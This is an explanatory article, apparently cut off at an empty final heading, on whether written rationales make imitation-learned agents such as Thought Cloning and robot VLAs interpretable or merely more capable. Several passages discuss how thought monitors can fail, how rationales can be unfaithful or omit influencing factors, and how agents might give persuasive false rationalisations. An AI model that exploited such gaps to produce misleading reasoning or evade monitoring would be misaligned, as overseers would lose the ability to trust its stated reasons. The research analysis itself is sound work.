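# Do written rationales make imitation-learned agents more interpretable, or only more capable?

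## Imitation learning with written rationales, and what counts as an explanation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recorded demonstrations, usually without a reward signal. The agent may be a character in a simulated grid world, a robot arm, a car, or a model that operates a computer, and the demonstrator is a person or another program. In some systems, the demonstrations pair actions with written rationales, which may be plans, descriptions of the scene, or justifications. The agent learns to produce such rationales along with its own actions.

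Designers tend to give two reasons for training agents on written rationales as well as actions. Hu and Clune (2023), for example, argue in *Thought Cloning* that the text makes an agent more capable, and that people can read it to diagnose mistakes or to halt the agent before it does something unsafe. The second claim depends on how the text relates to the agent's decisions, so a higher success rate is evidence only for the first.

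### Cloning actions, then cloning text

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. A dataset holds pairs of an observation o, such as a camera image, and the action a that the demonstrator took in that situation. Training fits a policy π, the function that turns observations into actions, to those pairs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, with no attempt to model what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. For a policy that outputs probabilities, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it:

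L = −Σ log π(a | o)

The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace this approach to 1964, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 1989 application to autonomous driving.

Imitation learning's best-known weakness is that the data cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A cloned policy makes small errors, such as a slightly misaligned grasp, and these lead to situations that are not in the data, where training has not determined what the policy does.

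With rationales, each training example becomes a triple (o, z, a), where z is the text. The policy writes first and acts second. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as a product:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The first factor generates the text from the observation. The second chooses the action, given the text and the observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss has one part for the text and one for the action, and a designer can weight them:

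L = −Σ [ α log π(z | o) + log π(a | z, o) ]

Hu and Clune train on a loss of this form, with α set to 2, and add the agent's instructions and past observations as inputs.

The o in the second factor matters because the action step usually still takes the observation as input. In the robot policy of *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), the image, the instruction and the generated reasoning all feed a single decoding step that outputs the motion. That step can compute the action from the reasoning, the image, or some mixture. The same problem arises in language models. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* that nothing stops a model from bypassing its written reasoning while the question is still in its input.

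Text can nonetheless improve performance in two ways, which *TacitVLA* (2026), a study of robot policies, separates. First, learning to write about objects and plans changes the model's internal representation, which the action step then uses. Second, the action step can attend to the text itself. The text then adds computation but no information, because the model generated it from the same context that the action step already has. A performance gain from rationales could come from either route, and the first does not require the action step to attend to the text.

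### Where training rationales come from

The most direct source is people who talk while they work. For *Game-TARS* (2025), a game-playing agent from ByteDance, annotators spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, at three or more key moments a minute. Software transcribed the speech, a language model cleaned it up, and a further step moved each thought next to the later action it best matched in meaning. This is probably as close to the player's thinking as is possible at scale, although the cleaning and moving also make thoughts and actions match better than they did in the recording. People also leave things out when they think aloud. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud over 136,876 actions in puzzle games with unknown rules. Participants did not voice every change in their thinking, and sometimes an interjection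 was the only sign of an insight.

Rationales generated from a solver are cleaner. Hu and Clune used a hand-coded program that solves their grid-world tasks and translated its internal state into English by fixed rules, producing lines such as "open red door to explore". Such text is true of the demonstrator by construction, because it describes the state that produced the action.

The remaining source of rationales is a model that writes reasons for recorded actions afterwards. This needs nothing from the original demonstrator, so it works on any log of behaviour. *UI-TARS* (2025), on an agent that operates graphical interfaces, notes that because the model is given the action before it writes the thought, the thought may fit the action without reflecting the real decision process. *Game-TARS* goes further and says it is nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thinking accurately.

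Better training text does not remove the main difficulty, though. Text translated from a solver's state accurately describes the solver, but the agent trained on that text is a different system and may produce the same words and moves through a different process.

### Plausible, faithful, functional

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. A rationale is *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

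Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines matter for agents that write rationales. The first is that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because raters can't see the model's reasoning and so can't check whether the explanation matches it. The second is that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be tested. This is relevant here because an agent that writes its reason before it acts looks interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will always be faithful, so they propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

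For agents that act, Foutter and colleagues add another property, calling reasoning *functional* if it improves the agent's decisions, whether or not it reflects how the agent makes them. They describe a car that meets a fallen tree, writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line permits crossing, and changes lane. That reasoning is faithful only if the stated facts determine the manoeuvre, so that without the tree the car would carry straight on. A rationale can be functional and unfaithful, for instance when training on text improved the car's vision but the text it writes has no effect on how it drives.

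These definitions have lasted better than the methods for applying them. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the 2020 definition of faithfulness but notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and the resulting conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

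### Predicting an action and explaining it

Some of the disagreement over whether rationales make agents "interpretable" comes from two uses of the word. A supervisor may want to know what the agent is about to do. For that, reliable agreement between text and action is enough. If "I will stop" comes before a stop 999 times in 1,000, the supervisor can plan around it, and it makes no difference whether the sentence produced the stop or whether both came from the same glance at the camera. (The supervisor does need the agreement to persist in new conditions, which a record from old conditions cannot guarantee.)

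An investigator after a crash instead wants to know why the car acted, which requires a causal link between the stated reason and the action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, study driving models built on vision-language models. They identify two claims in a sentence like "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down": that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a real cause of the slowing. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, similarly distinguish between monitoring language models for properties of the output and monitoring for what influenced it.

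An explanation can help people predict whether a system's answer is right without showing what caused the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

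### Two cars and a hundred junctions

Even when the training rationales are good, the imitation loss cannot guarantee the causal link, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a demonstrator reaches 100 junctions, 50 blocked and 50 clear. At each one, the demonstrator either writes "blocked" and stops, or writes "clear" and drives on. Two cars learn from these demonstrations to write the correct word every time. Car A then chooses its action using only the word it wrote, while Car B uses only its camera.

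| Camera shows | Sentence reads | Junctions in the data | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | "blocked" | 50 | stops | stops |
| clear | "clear" | 50 | drives on | drives on |
| blocked | "clear" | 0 | drives on | stops |
| clear | "blocked" | 0 | stops | drives on |

Both cars drive perfectly and act as their sentences state all 100 times. If each gives probability 1 to the right sentence and the right action, every logarithm in the loss is zero, so their losses are also identical. But if we swap the sentences, putting "clear" at each blocked junction and "blocked" at each clear one, and leave the camera input unchanged, Car A changes its action all 100 times while Car B never does.

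The loss is a sum over the training data, which fill only the first two rows of the table, where z and o always match. A policy's actions in the last two rows, where z and o conflict, therefore don't affect the loss. Intermediate policies fit equally well. For example, a car that stops if either its sentence or its camera indicates an obstacle also has zero loss, and swapping the sentences changes its action 50 times, only at the clear junctions.

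More test junctions of the same kind would not help, because z and o match there too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem that many different models can score equally well on held-out data but may behave very differently elsewhere, and training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. In their experiments, even changing the random seed was enough to produce such differences. They recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to distinguish between models with equally good ordinary scores.

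De Haan and colleagues had already described a version of this in driving, where the sentence is replaced by a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, while a policy with the dashboard masked has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both reach low training loss, but only the second drives well. The light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the demonstrated action without the reasoning the task was meant to require. They also reproduce results from a simulated driving study in which a policy with access to the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

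The cases in the last two rows of the table also occur outside the laboratory, whenever a car writes a wrong sentence. Car A then makes the mistake it has written down, while car B still does the right thing, so its sentences and actions no longer agree every time.

### What would force the action through the text

One way to rule out car B is to hide the observation from the action step, so that π(a | z, o) becomes π(a | z). Foutter and colleagues take a strict chain of this sort as their ideal, in which the scene description depends on the camera, the justification on the description, the manoeuvre on the justification, and the path on the manoeuvre alone. They call this a strong assumption. In practice, they train a critic to score whether the parts are consistent, but they concede that a policy can write consistent text and still act without relying on it.

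Hiding the input lowers accuracy when the rationale omits something the decision needs. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, measured this drop on language tasks, using human-written rationales. On a commonsense test with five answer choices, a model that saw only the choices and the rationale scored 68.6%, and a model that also saw the question scored 80.8%. The gap was 5.6 points on a version with three choices, and only about one point on a dataset whose annotators were told to write self-contained reasons. The rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense to a reader who knows the question but is much less useful without it.

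Viteri and colleagues trained language models under the same restriction. Their model scored 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 63.3% for a matched model that could still see the question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 55.5% and 68.7%, though the restricted model did slightly better on a science test. Corrupting the text damaged the restricted models' predictions more, which showed the dependence on the text that the researchers wanted. The restriction would probably reduce performance more for a car or a robot arm, since an ordinary sentence does not specify the exact curve of a road or the angle of a grasp.

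Even then, we know that the agent acts on the text, but not why it wrote that text. Viteri and colleagues aim for text that suffices for the answer, and do not claim that it describes the whole internal process. Car A acts on the word "blocked", but it might write that word because the camera shows a fallen tree or because its own speed is already dropping.

The other way to make the action depend on the text is to set a task too hard to solve without writing. A Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, performs a limited number of serial steps for each token (a word or part of one) it produces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

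Experiments on language models broadly support this. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning, cut off the rest and made the model continue. On GSM8K, where the model was mostly right to begin with, it ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning problems, it did so in 40.9%. The kinds of alteration differed between the two sets, but when Jia and Mu altered only numbers in both, the rate still rose sixteenfold from GSM8K to the harder arithmetic. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model's internal activity. On easy questions, the answer could be read from that activity well before it was evident from the text, while on hard questions the two developed together.

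Even when a model needs to write to reach the right answer, its text can omit factors that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues studied a difficult medical diagnosis task, including cases where the model almost never found the right answer without writing. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in those cases, but the text almost never mentioned it. This can happen, they explain, because a model may need to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take account of something like the patient's age in a single unwritten step. A blocked junction, in any case, is far too simple to require writing, because it can be recognized at a glance.

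### Four tests

*Agreement* is the share of cases in which the action matches the one given in the text, and both cars score 100%. An *ablation* removes one thing, such as the text or the training on it, and measures the loss in performance. A third car trained on the same junctions without any sentences would also drive perfectly, so this ablation would show no benefit from rationales, even though car A cannot drive without its own. Manalu and colleagues note more generally that comparing models trained with and without reasoning does not show whether a given model's path depends on what it wrote.

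An *edit test* does address that. It changes the text, keeps all other inputs fixed, and checks whether the action changes. Because a model may react to any change of wording, Manalu and colleagues subtract its reaction to a paraphrase. *Changing the scene*, for example by erasing the obstacle from the camera image, tests whether the text and the action depend on the cause given in the text. This test cannot distinguish cars A and B, because both would write "clear" and drive on, but it would expose a car that writes "blocked" because it is already slowing down.

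## Thought Cloning: a grid-world agent taught to write its plan

Hu and Clune most clearly state the claim that written rationales make an agent both more capable and easier to interpret. Their method, Thought Cloning, trains an agent to copy a demonstrator's thoughts as well as its actions. Their experiments are a good place to start because the setting is simple. They train networks from scratch in a simulated grid world, and anyone can look up the demonstrator's reasons in its code.

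### Two generators and one loss

The agent has two parts. At every step, the Thought Generator writes a short sentence, and the Action Generator then picks a move. The Thought Generator receives the mission (a written instruction), every observation so far and every earlier thought. The Action Generator receives the mission, the observations and only the newest thought. With m for the mission and t for the time step, the two-part loss becomes:

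L = −Σₜ [ α log π_T(zₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ₋₁) + log π_A(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, zₜ) ], with α = 2

Hu and Clune also include a small term that discourages the agent from becoming too certain of a single action.

Because the action term includes the observations, this loss does not require the Action Generator to use the sentence, which is the same weakness as in the junction example. As the loss is written, the two generators have separate weights, and the gradient of the action loss can't pass back through a sampled word to the network that generated it. Learning to write could improve the internal representation of a single network that did both jobs, but it does not improve the Action Generator's, so if the thoughts help this agent act, they must do so through the text.

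Separate weights also mean that α mostly scales how strongly the Thought Generator learns. In a shared network, a higher α would favour good text over good actions.

### A solver's plan in English

The test environment is BossLevel, the hardest in a family of grid worlds called BabyAI. Nine rooms hold coloured balls, boxes and keys, and some of the doors are locked. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and can't see through walls or closed doors. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or drop an object, and open or close a door. Missions combine four kinds of task (go to an object, pick one up, open a door, put one object next to another), sometimes in a required order, and can take hundreds of steps.

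The solver that supplied the thoughts comes with BabyAI and keeps its current plan on an internal stack. Hu and Clune ran it to produce one million demonstrations, with a sentence for each step. In one demonstration, the mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and to pick up the green key. The text for step 6 is "pickup blue key to complete PutNext mission", and the solver picks up the key. It then explores, opens a green door and a red one, drops the blue key at step 38, and picks up the green key at step 213.

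During training, the Action Generator can receive either the solver's sentence or the one the Thought Generator just wrote. Hu and Clune began with only the solver's sentences and steadily lowered their share to zero, so by the end the agent acted on its own text, as it must when deployed.

### How much the thoughts improved performance

Hu and Clune tested the agents on BossLevel environments that were not in the training data. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over five training runs.

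| Agent | Parameters | Training episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% ± 0.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
| Behavioural cloning, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% ± 1.7 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% ± 2.1 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% ± 1.0 |
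| Thought Cloning architecture, no thought supervision | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% ± 12.4 |

Thought Cloning failed 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for ordinary behavioural cloning. The best action-only agent, with a slightly larger network and twice as many episodes, still failed 7.3% of the time, so neither network size nor the number of demonstrations explains the gain.

The gap in the last row is much larger, about 31 points, but I think it poorly measures what the thoughts contribute. For this control, Hu and Clune kept the two-part architecture but removed the loss on the text. They passed the Thought Generator's raw word scores to the Action Generator in place of a sentence, so that the action loss could train both parts. This agent did far worse than a plain cloned agent a quarter of its size, and its results varied widely between runs. That suggests an unsupervised channel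 of this kind is hard to train, which is a different problem from lacking thoughts.

Hu and Clune also report that Thought Cloning learns much faster than the behavioural-cloning baseline, but this is harder to judge because they trained it with a learning rate ten times higher.

They then tested both agents on environments increasingly unlike the training set, measured on two scales of difficulty. Behavioural difficulty is the number of steps the solver needs. Cognitive difficulty is the mission's total points: one for each task of going to an object, picking one up or opening a door, two for each task of putting objects together, and one for each ordering constraint. The mission with the blue ball and green key scores 3. Training environments averaged 84 steps and 2.7 points, and the hardest tests needed more than 425 steps or scored 9 points. Thought Cloning did better at every level,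 and its lead grew with difficulty. It also adapted better when the researchers trained both agents further on the harder environments, except at a cognitive difficulty of 4, where both were already close to perfect.

These are longer and more complicated versions of familiar missions, with the same objects, actions and sentence patterns. The hardest ones were rare in training but not wholly absent. Based on the probabilities Hu and Clune give, a million episodes would contain up to about 57 of the longest and 160 of the most complex. The results are good evidence that written plans help an agent handle longer missions, but they provide little evidence about how it would cope with a new kind of object or task.

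The benefit can vanish on simple problems. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) compares the two methods on multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Language models fine-tuned on an expert algorithm's choices did about as well without written reasoning as with it, roughly matching the expert in both cases. There is little to plan when choosing among a few options, and the researchers expect thoughts to matter more on harder tasks, as they did in BabyAI.

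### Announced actions and halted agents

To measure interpretability, Hu and Clune introduced the Future Action Declaration Score:

score = non-navigation actions announced in the agent's thoughts beforehand ÷ all non-navigation actions

The score is the fraction of non-navigation actions (picking up objects, dropping them and toggling doors) that the agent announced, so an agent that announced 198 of 200 would score 0.99. Thought Cloning agents scored close to 1 both on environments like those in training and on harder ones.

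This measures agreement between the agent's sentences and its actions. High agreement in familiar environments is unsurprising, since the solver's sentences usually name the next such action and the agent learned to copy both the sentences and the actions. Agreement also held on missions where the agent failed more often, which is more informative because a supervisor most needs warnings when the agent is struggling.

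The score counts actions that the agent took without announcing them, but not plans that it announced and never carried out. It also leaves out the agent's stated reason for an action. The thought "open red door to explore" gives exploration as the reason, but opening that door might instead be part of the mission. An agent could always name the right door but give the wrong reason and still get a perfect score.

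Hu and Clune next used the agent's thoughts to decide when to stop it, a procedure they call Precrime Intervention. After training, they declared a behaviour unsafe and halted the agent when that behaviour appeared in its thoughts. In three tests, they forbade touching any red item, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission requested. The last is the hardest case, since the agent was trained to do what the test forbade. Halting removed almost all of the unsafe behaviour in all three tests, without changing the agent's weights.

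The procedure only requires the sentence to predict the action, whether or not it influences the action. The tests show that the warning comes early enough to be useful and that a supervisor can choose the rule later. But they measure only the share of episodes containing a forbidden act. A monitor could bring that share to zero by halting every episode, so the measure does not show how many harmless episodes were interrupted.

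The conditions also made monitoring easier. The thoughts follow a few fixed patterns, so a monitor can probably find a forbidden plan by matching words, and nothing in training rewarded the agent for getting past a monitor.

### Replacing the agent's thoughts

The best evidence that the actions use the text comes from a different test, in which Hu and Clune replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's and let the Action Generator choose the moves. The agent then performed nearly optimally, even in the hardest environments, where it did much worse with its own thoughts. An Action Generator that ignored the text could not have improved, so the agent cannot be a grid-world equivalent of car B, which drives by its camera alone.

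Hu and Clune conclude from this that people can steer the agent by giving it better thoughts, and that most of its remaining failures come from poor planning rather than poor control. Both conclusions seem right, but the test covers only one kind of replacement. The solver's thoughts are correct and fit what the agent sees, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do if its text and its view conflicted. Testing that requires inserting wrong thoughts, as later experiments on robots do.

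An accident during development comes close to such a test. In an early version, Hu and Clune trained the Action Generator only on the solver's thoughts. The agent looked promising in training but often failed in testing. When they read its thoughts, they found it repeating bad plans. In one episode it wrote at step 53 that it would pick up a blue box, and it was still pursuing that plan at the 2,880-step limit. They realised that the agent had seen only perfect thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one.

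The first remedy was to switch abruptly from the solver's thoughts to the agent's own partway through training, but the agent then produced nonsense such as "pickup door door". Gradually lowering the share of solver thoughts worked much better, and the final agent could drop a mistaken plan and try another.

Here the text helped developers find a fault. From a log of the moves, they could have seen that the agent was making no progress, but probably not which plan it was stuck on. The example is a weaker argument for adding text in the first place, because the faults lay in how the agent learned to write and use its thoughts, and an agent trained by behavioural cloning doesn't write any.

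The remedy may also have weakened the link between thought and action. When the agent trains on its own sentences, some of them are wrong, but it must still copy the solver's action. Training then favors an Action Generator that ignores bad sentences and relies on its observations. This makes the agent more robust, but it also makes the text a less complete guide to the agent's choices. The near-optimal results with solver thoughts show that the final agent still used the text a great deal, but they don't show how much it used sentences that its observations contradicted.

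### From a solver's plan to human speech

All these results depend on text that accurately described the demonstrator. Hu and Clune treat this text as a stand-in for human speech, and hope to train future agents on internet videos of people talking as they act, such as narrated Minecraft games. Software could infer the players' actions from the video, and transcripts would supply their thoughts. Hu and Clune expect filters to remove remarks like "please subscribe to my channel", and large amounts of data to compensate for much of the remaining noise.

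To imitate such noise, they gave each step of the solver's demonstrations a 1% chance of starting a segment with a random thought and one to six random actions. Thought Cloning still worked, but a model can average out random errors because they don't favour any particular falsehood. When people misreport their own reasons, their errors may follow a pattern that a model can learn.

Hu and Clune acknowledge this danger. They warn that an agent could inherit human flaws, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations", and say that their method is not a comprehensive safety solution. They argue that visible thoughts let people catch such flaws before they lead to actions. This works when the agent openly states a bad plan, but much less well when it gives a persuasive rationalisation, because the reader then has no reason to step in.

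Other developers have used recorded human speech in systems that explain actions without choosing them. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), players of the arcade game *Frogger* explained their moves aloud, and a separate network learned from their speech to produce a rationale for any action by a game-playing agent. The paper acknowledges that these rationales need not reveal the agent's true decision process. Wayve, a self-driving company, claimed more for LINGO-1, which it announced in September 2023, a few months after Thought Cloning appeared. It said the model, trained on commentary that expert drivers gave while driving, could explain the reasoning behind driving actions and would greatly improve the interpretability of its driving system.

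Data is the obvious obstacle for agents that write thoughts and then act on them. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) criticises Thought Cloning for requiring an annotated human thought at every step of a demonstration. People can't supply thoughts for steps as small as a single left turn, although a solver can.

ByteDance has nonetheless trained computer-operating agents on human speech at scale. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the company first asked annotators to add reasons to recorded actions, but this was ineffective. It then installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them talk as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked through unfamiliar ones by trial and error. Language models rewrote the transcripts into coherent reasoning, and a further step varied the wording and enriched the reasoning. The agent outperformed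 its predecessor on every reported benchmark, but its training also included reinforcement learning and many other kinds of data, so the scores do not measure how much the speech helped.

*Game-TARS* is closer to what Hu and Clune had in mind. Its training data include 127 billion tokens of narrated play from 500 games. The spoken thoughts were often too abstract to guide the next action, a problem that solver text never has. Some players also stopped playing to talk, which left a large amount of reasoning attached to no action.

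To fix this, the developers had the agent write new thoughts at the steps where it had failed to predict the player's action without thinking. They kept a thought only if the agent then predicted the action correctly. A language model shortened these thoughts. This procedure selects for functional rationales, because it keeps text that accompanies a correct action where the agent had failed without text. It does not check whether the player had any such thought.

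The developers then compared three ways of running the agent: with no thoughts, with a thought at every step, and with thoughts only at selected steps. In Minecraft the success rates were 55%, 45% and 63%. In *2048*, a number puzzle that rewards planning, the scores were 445, 986 and 924. In the shooting game *Doom*, where speed matters, they were 13.2, 7.2 and 11.5, so the agent did best with no thoughts. One main cause of the losses was that the agent wrongly concluded in its reasoning that it had reached a goal and stopped acting too soon. If that diagnosis is right, the text influenced the agent's behaviour in those episodes and made it worse.

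Human speech is also less precise than a solver's plan. Liu and colleagues recorded people playing unfamiliar puzzle games and found that in half of the 144 successful playthroughs, the player described a rule but left out some of its conditions, timing or size. One player said an enemy followed the player's path but didn't mention that it moved with a delay. Such a remark can accurately report a vague idea. An agent trained to write similar remarks would have to get the missing details from somewhere other than its text.

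Researchers can ask for more precise speech, but this makes it less spontaneous. For *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used head-mounted cameras to record 50 volunteers doing household tasks. Each volunteer announced an overall plan and then stated every movement before making it, down to which hand would pull the fridge handle. Vision-language models fine-tuned on these recordings became better at planning and at following instructions. The recordings capture intentions that narration after the fact tends to lose, such as a plan to walk straight ahead that changes because a chair is in the way. However, the volunteers had practised speaking in this form and were instructed to make their words and movements agree. The researchers also told them to add at least one obstacle that their opening plan left out, so a volunteer who appears to discover a bag in front of the fridge may have put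 it there.

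## Robot arms trained on reasoning but run without it

Thought Cloning used one network to write thoughts and another to choose moves, so the thoughts could help only through their text. Most robot policies that write their reasoning use a single network for both jobs, so learning to write the reasoning may also improve the arm's movements directly. Robotics researchers have tried to separate these two effects, largely because writing hundreds of tokens before each movement is slow and they wanted to know whether they could skip it.

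### Plans, movements and object positions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations so that it outputs actions. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, outputs seven tokens per action: six for changes in the gripper's position and rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write out its reasoning before it acts. The policy restates the task, lists a plan, chooses the current subtask and names a movement, such as "move left". It then writes the pixel position of the gripper and the coordinates of a box around each object. This raises its output from 7 to 350 tokens per step.

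Software generated all the training text from Bridge V2, a collection of 60,000 recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. One model described each scene and another located the objects. A program converted the arm's recorded motion over the next four steps into one of 729 stock phrases. Gemini, a Google language model, then used the task, the scene description and these phrases to write a plan, the subtasks and a brief reason for each movement. Like other rationales written after the fact, these reasons may not match what the operators were thinking.

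Training on this text still improved performance. In 314 real-world trials per policy, the reasoning policy succeeded 66% of the time from a familiar camera angle and 64% from a new one. The same base model, trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning, succeeded 44% and 30% of the time. A policy that wrote only about plans and subtasks reached 48% from both angles. Much of the gain therefore depended on also writing about movements and positions.

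Zawalski and colleagues also presented the text as a way to diagnose failures and let people correct the robot in words. In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the policy had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm reached for the hammer. They warn that a policy could write one plan and follow another, but report that text and action often correlated strongly. That correlation would also arise if a single misreading of the image produced both the label and the reach.

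### Three explanations for the gain

The better policy both trained on the text and wrote it at run time, so its higher success rate could come from either. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), whose team included several of the same researchers, tested three explanations.

Reasoning may improve the network's internal representations. A policy that has to write where the carrot is must extract the carrot's position from the image, and it can use the same information to reach for it. If this explains the gain, much of the benefit should remain when the policy stops writing. Chen and colleagues tested this with three kinds of training:

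- *Reasoning pre-training* teaches the model to write the reasoning, and afterwards trains it on actions alone.
- *Reasoning co-training* mixes the two jobs, but each training example contains either reasoning or an action, never both.
- *Reasoning dropout* puts the reasoning before the action, as in the original method, but leaves out a random number of reasoning steps, from none to all of them. The policy therefore also learns to act without any text.

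Alternatively, reasoning may make the task easier to learn. A policy could first learn the simple link between "move left" and an arm motion, then learn the full mapping from an image to a motion. To isolate this effect, the researchers used *scaffolding*, which is reasoning dropout without the loss on the text, so the policy sees reasoning during training but never learns to write it.

The text may instead help only because more tokens allow more computation per action. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning with *thinking tokens*, a string of 50 to 350 meaningless full stops.

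They compared these policies on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They built two harder versions, one with objects in unfamiliar starting positions and another that also added distracting objects. They ran 121,500 trials in simulation and 444 on a real arm.

| Policy | Learns to write reasoning | Action step sees reasoning in training | Output before the action at run time | Standard LIBERO-90 | Average of three versions |
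|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | yes | yes | reasoning | 90.8% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning dropout | yes | sometimes | none | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | yes, beforehand | no | none | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Scaffolding | no | sometimes | none | 84.1% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning co-training | yes, in separate examples | no | none | 84.2% | 69.3% |
| Standard VLA | no | no | none | 82.0% | 67.4% |
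| Thinking tokens | no | no | none (full stops in the input) | 78.9–79.8% | 63.4–63.9% |

Reasoning dropout performed almost as well as full reasoning without generating any written reasoning. On average across the three versions, pre-training raised the standard VLA's score by 5.4 points, scaffolding by 2.9 and co-training by 1.9, while thinking tokens lowered it by 3.8.

Scaffolding and dropout differ only in whether the policy learns to write the reasoning, and dropout did 6.1 points better. Co-training also teaches the policy to write the reasoning but never gives the text to the action step, and it did 7.1 points worse than dropout. Dropout therefore did best by combining learning to produce the reasoning with learning to act with it as input. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained network learns the two tasks with largely separate parameters, so little carries over between them.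 This is a guess, because they measured success rates and did not examine the networks' internals.

The thinking tokens only partly test the computation hypothesis. A model that writes reasoning reads each word back in, so later steps can build on earlier results. A row of identical full stops gives the network more room to compute in parallel but can't carry an intermediate result forward in this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and they ran the test on a fairly small model of about a billion parameters. The near-tie between dropout and full reasoning is better evidence that these simulated tasks did not need the extra computation.

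### Errors that writing prevented

Written reasoning still helped on a real arm, with more varied tasks modelled on Bridge. The arm succeeded in 77.5% of trials with full reasoning, 69.4% with reasoning pre-training, 60.4% with reasoning dropout and 50.5% with the standard VLA.

The comparison between full reasoning and dropout is unusually clean because both used the same weights, so a difference in what the policy had learned can't explain any gap in success. Many of the Bridge demonstrations had no reasoning labels, so the policy that Zawalski and colleagues released had already learned to act without text. Chen and colleagues ran it with reasoning on and off, and its success rate was 17 points lower with reasoning off. Some of that drop may reflect less practice at acting without text.

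Without its reasoning, the policy mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. When it had to put a carrot or mushroom on a raised plate or pot, it succeeded 58.3% of the time with reasoning and 25.0% without. In one failure, the arm collided with the platform and the pot. When it had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with reasoning and 22.2% without. It seems plausible that writing an object's coordinates, or a reason to move up, helped the policy avoid these errors. But the policy did better without reasoning when placing a mushroom or a carrot to the left or right of the other, although each task had few trials.

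Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's 90 tasks are so repetitive that a policy can absorb the reasoning during training, whereas Bridge contains thousands of tasks. Even on Bridge, however, pre-training alone achieved about 70% of full reasoning's gain over the standard VLA. It also ran as fast as the standard VLA, at more than three actions per second, compared with about one for full reasoning.

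Text also doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. In some reported cases, a policy wrote incorrect or invented details and still completed its task.

### How much a success rate can tell us

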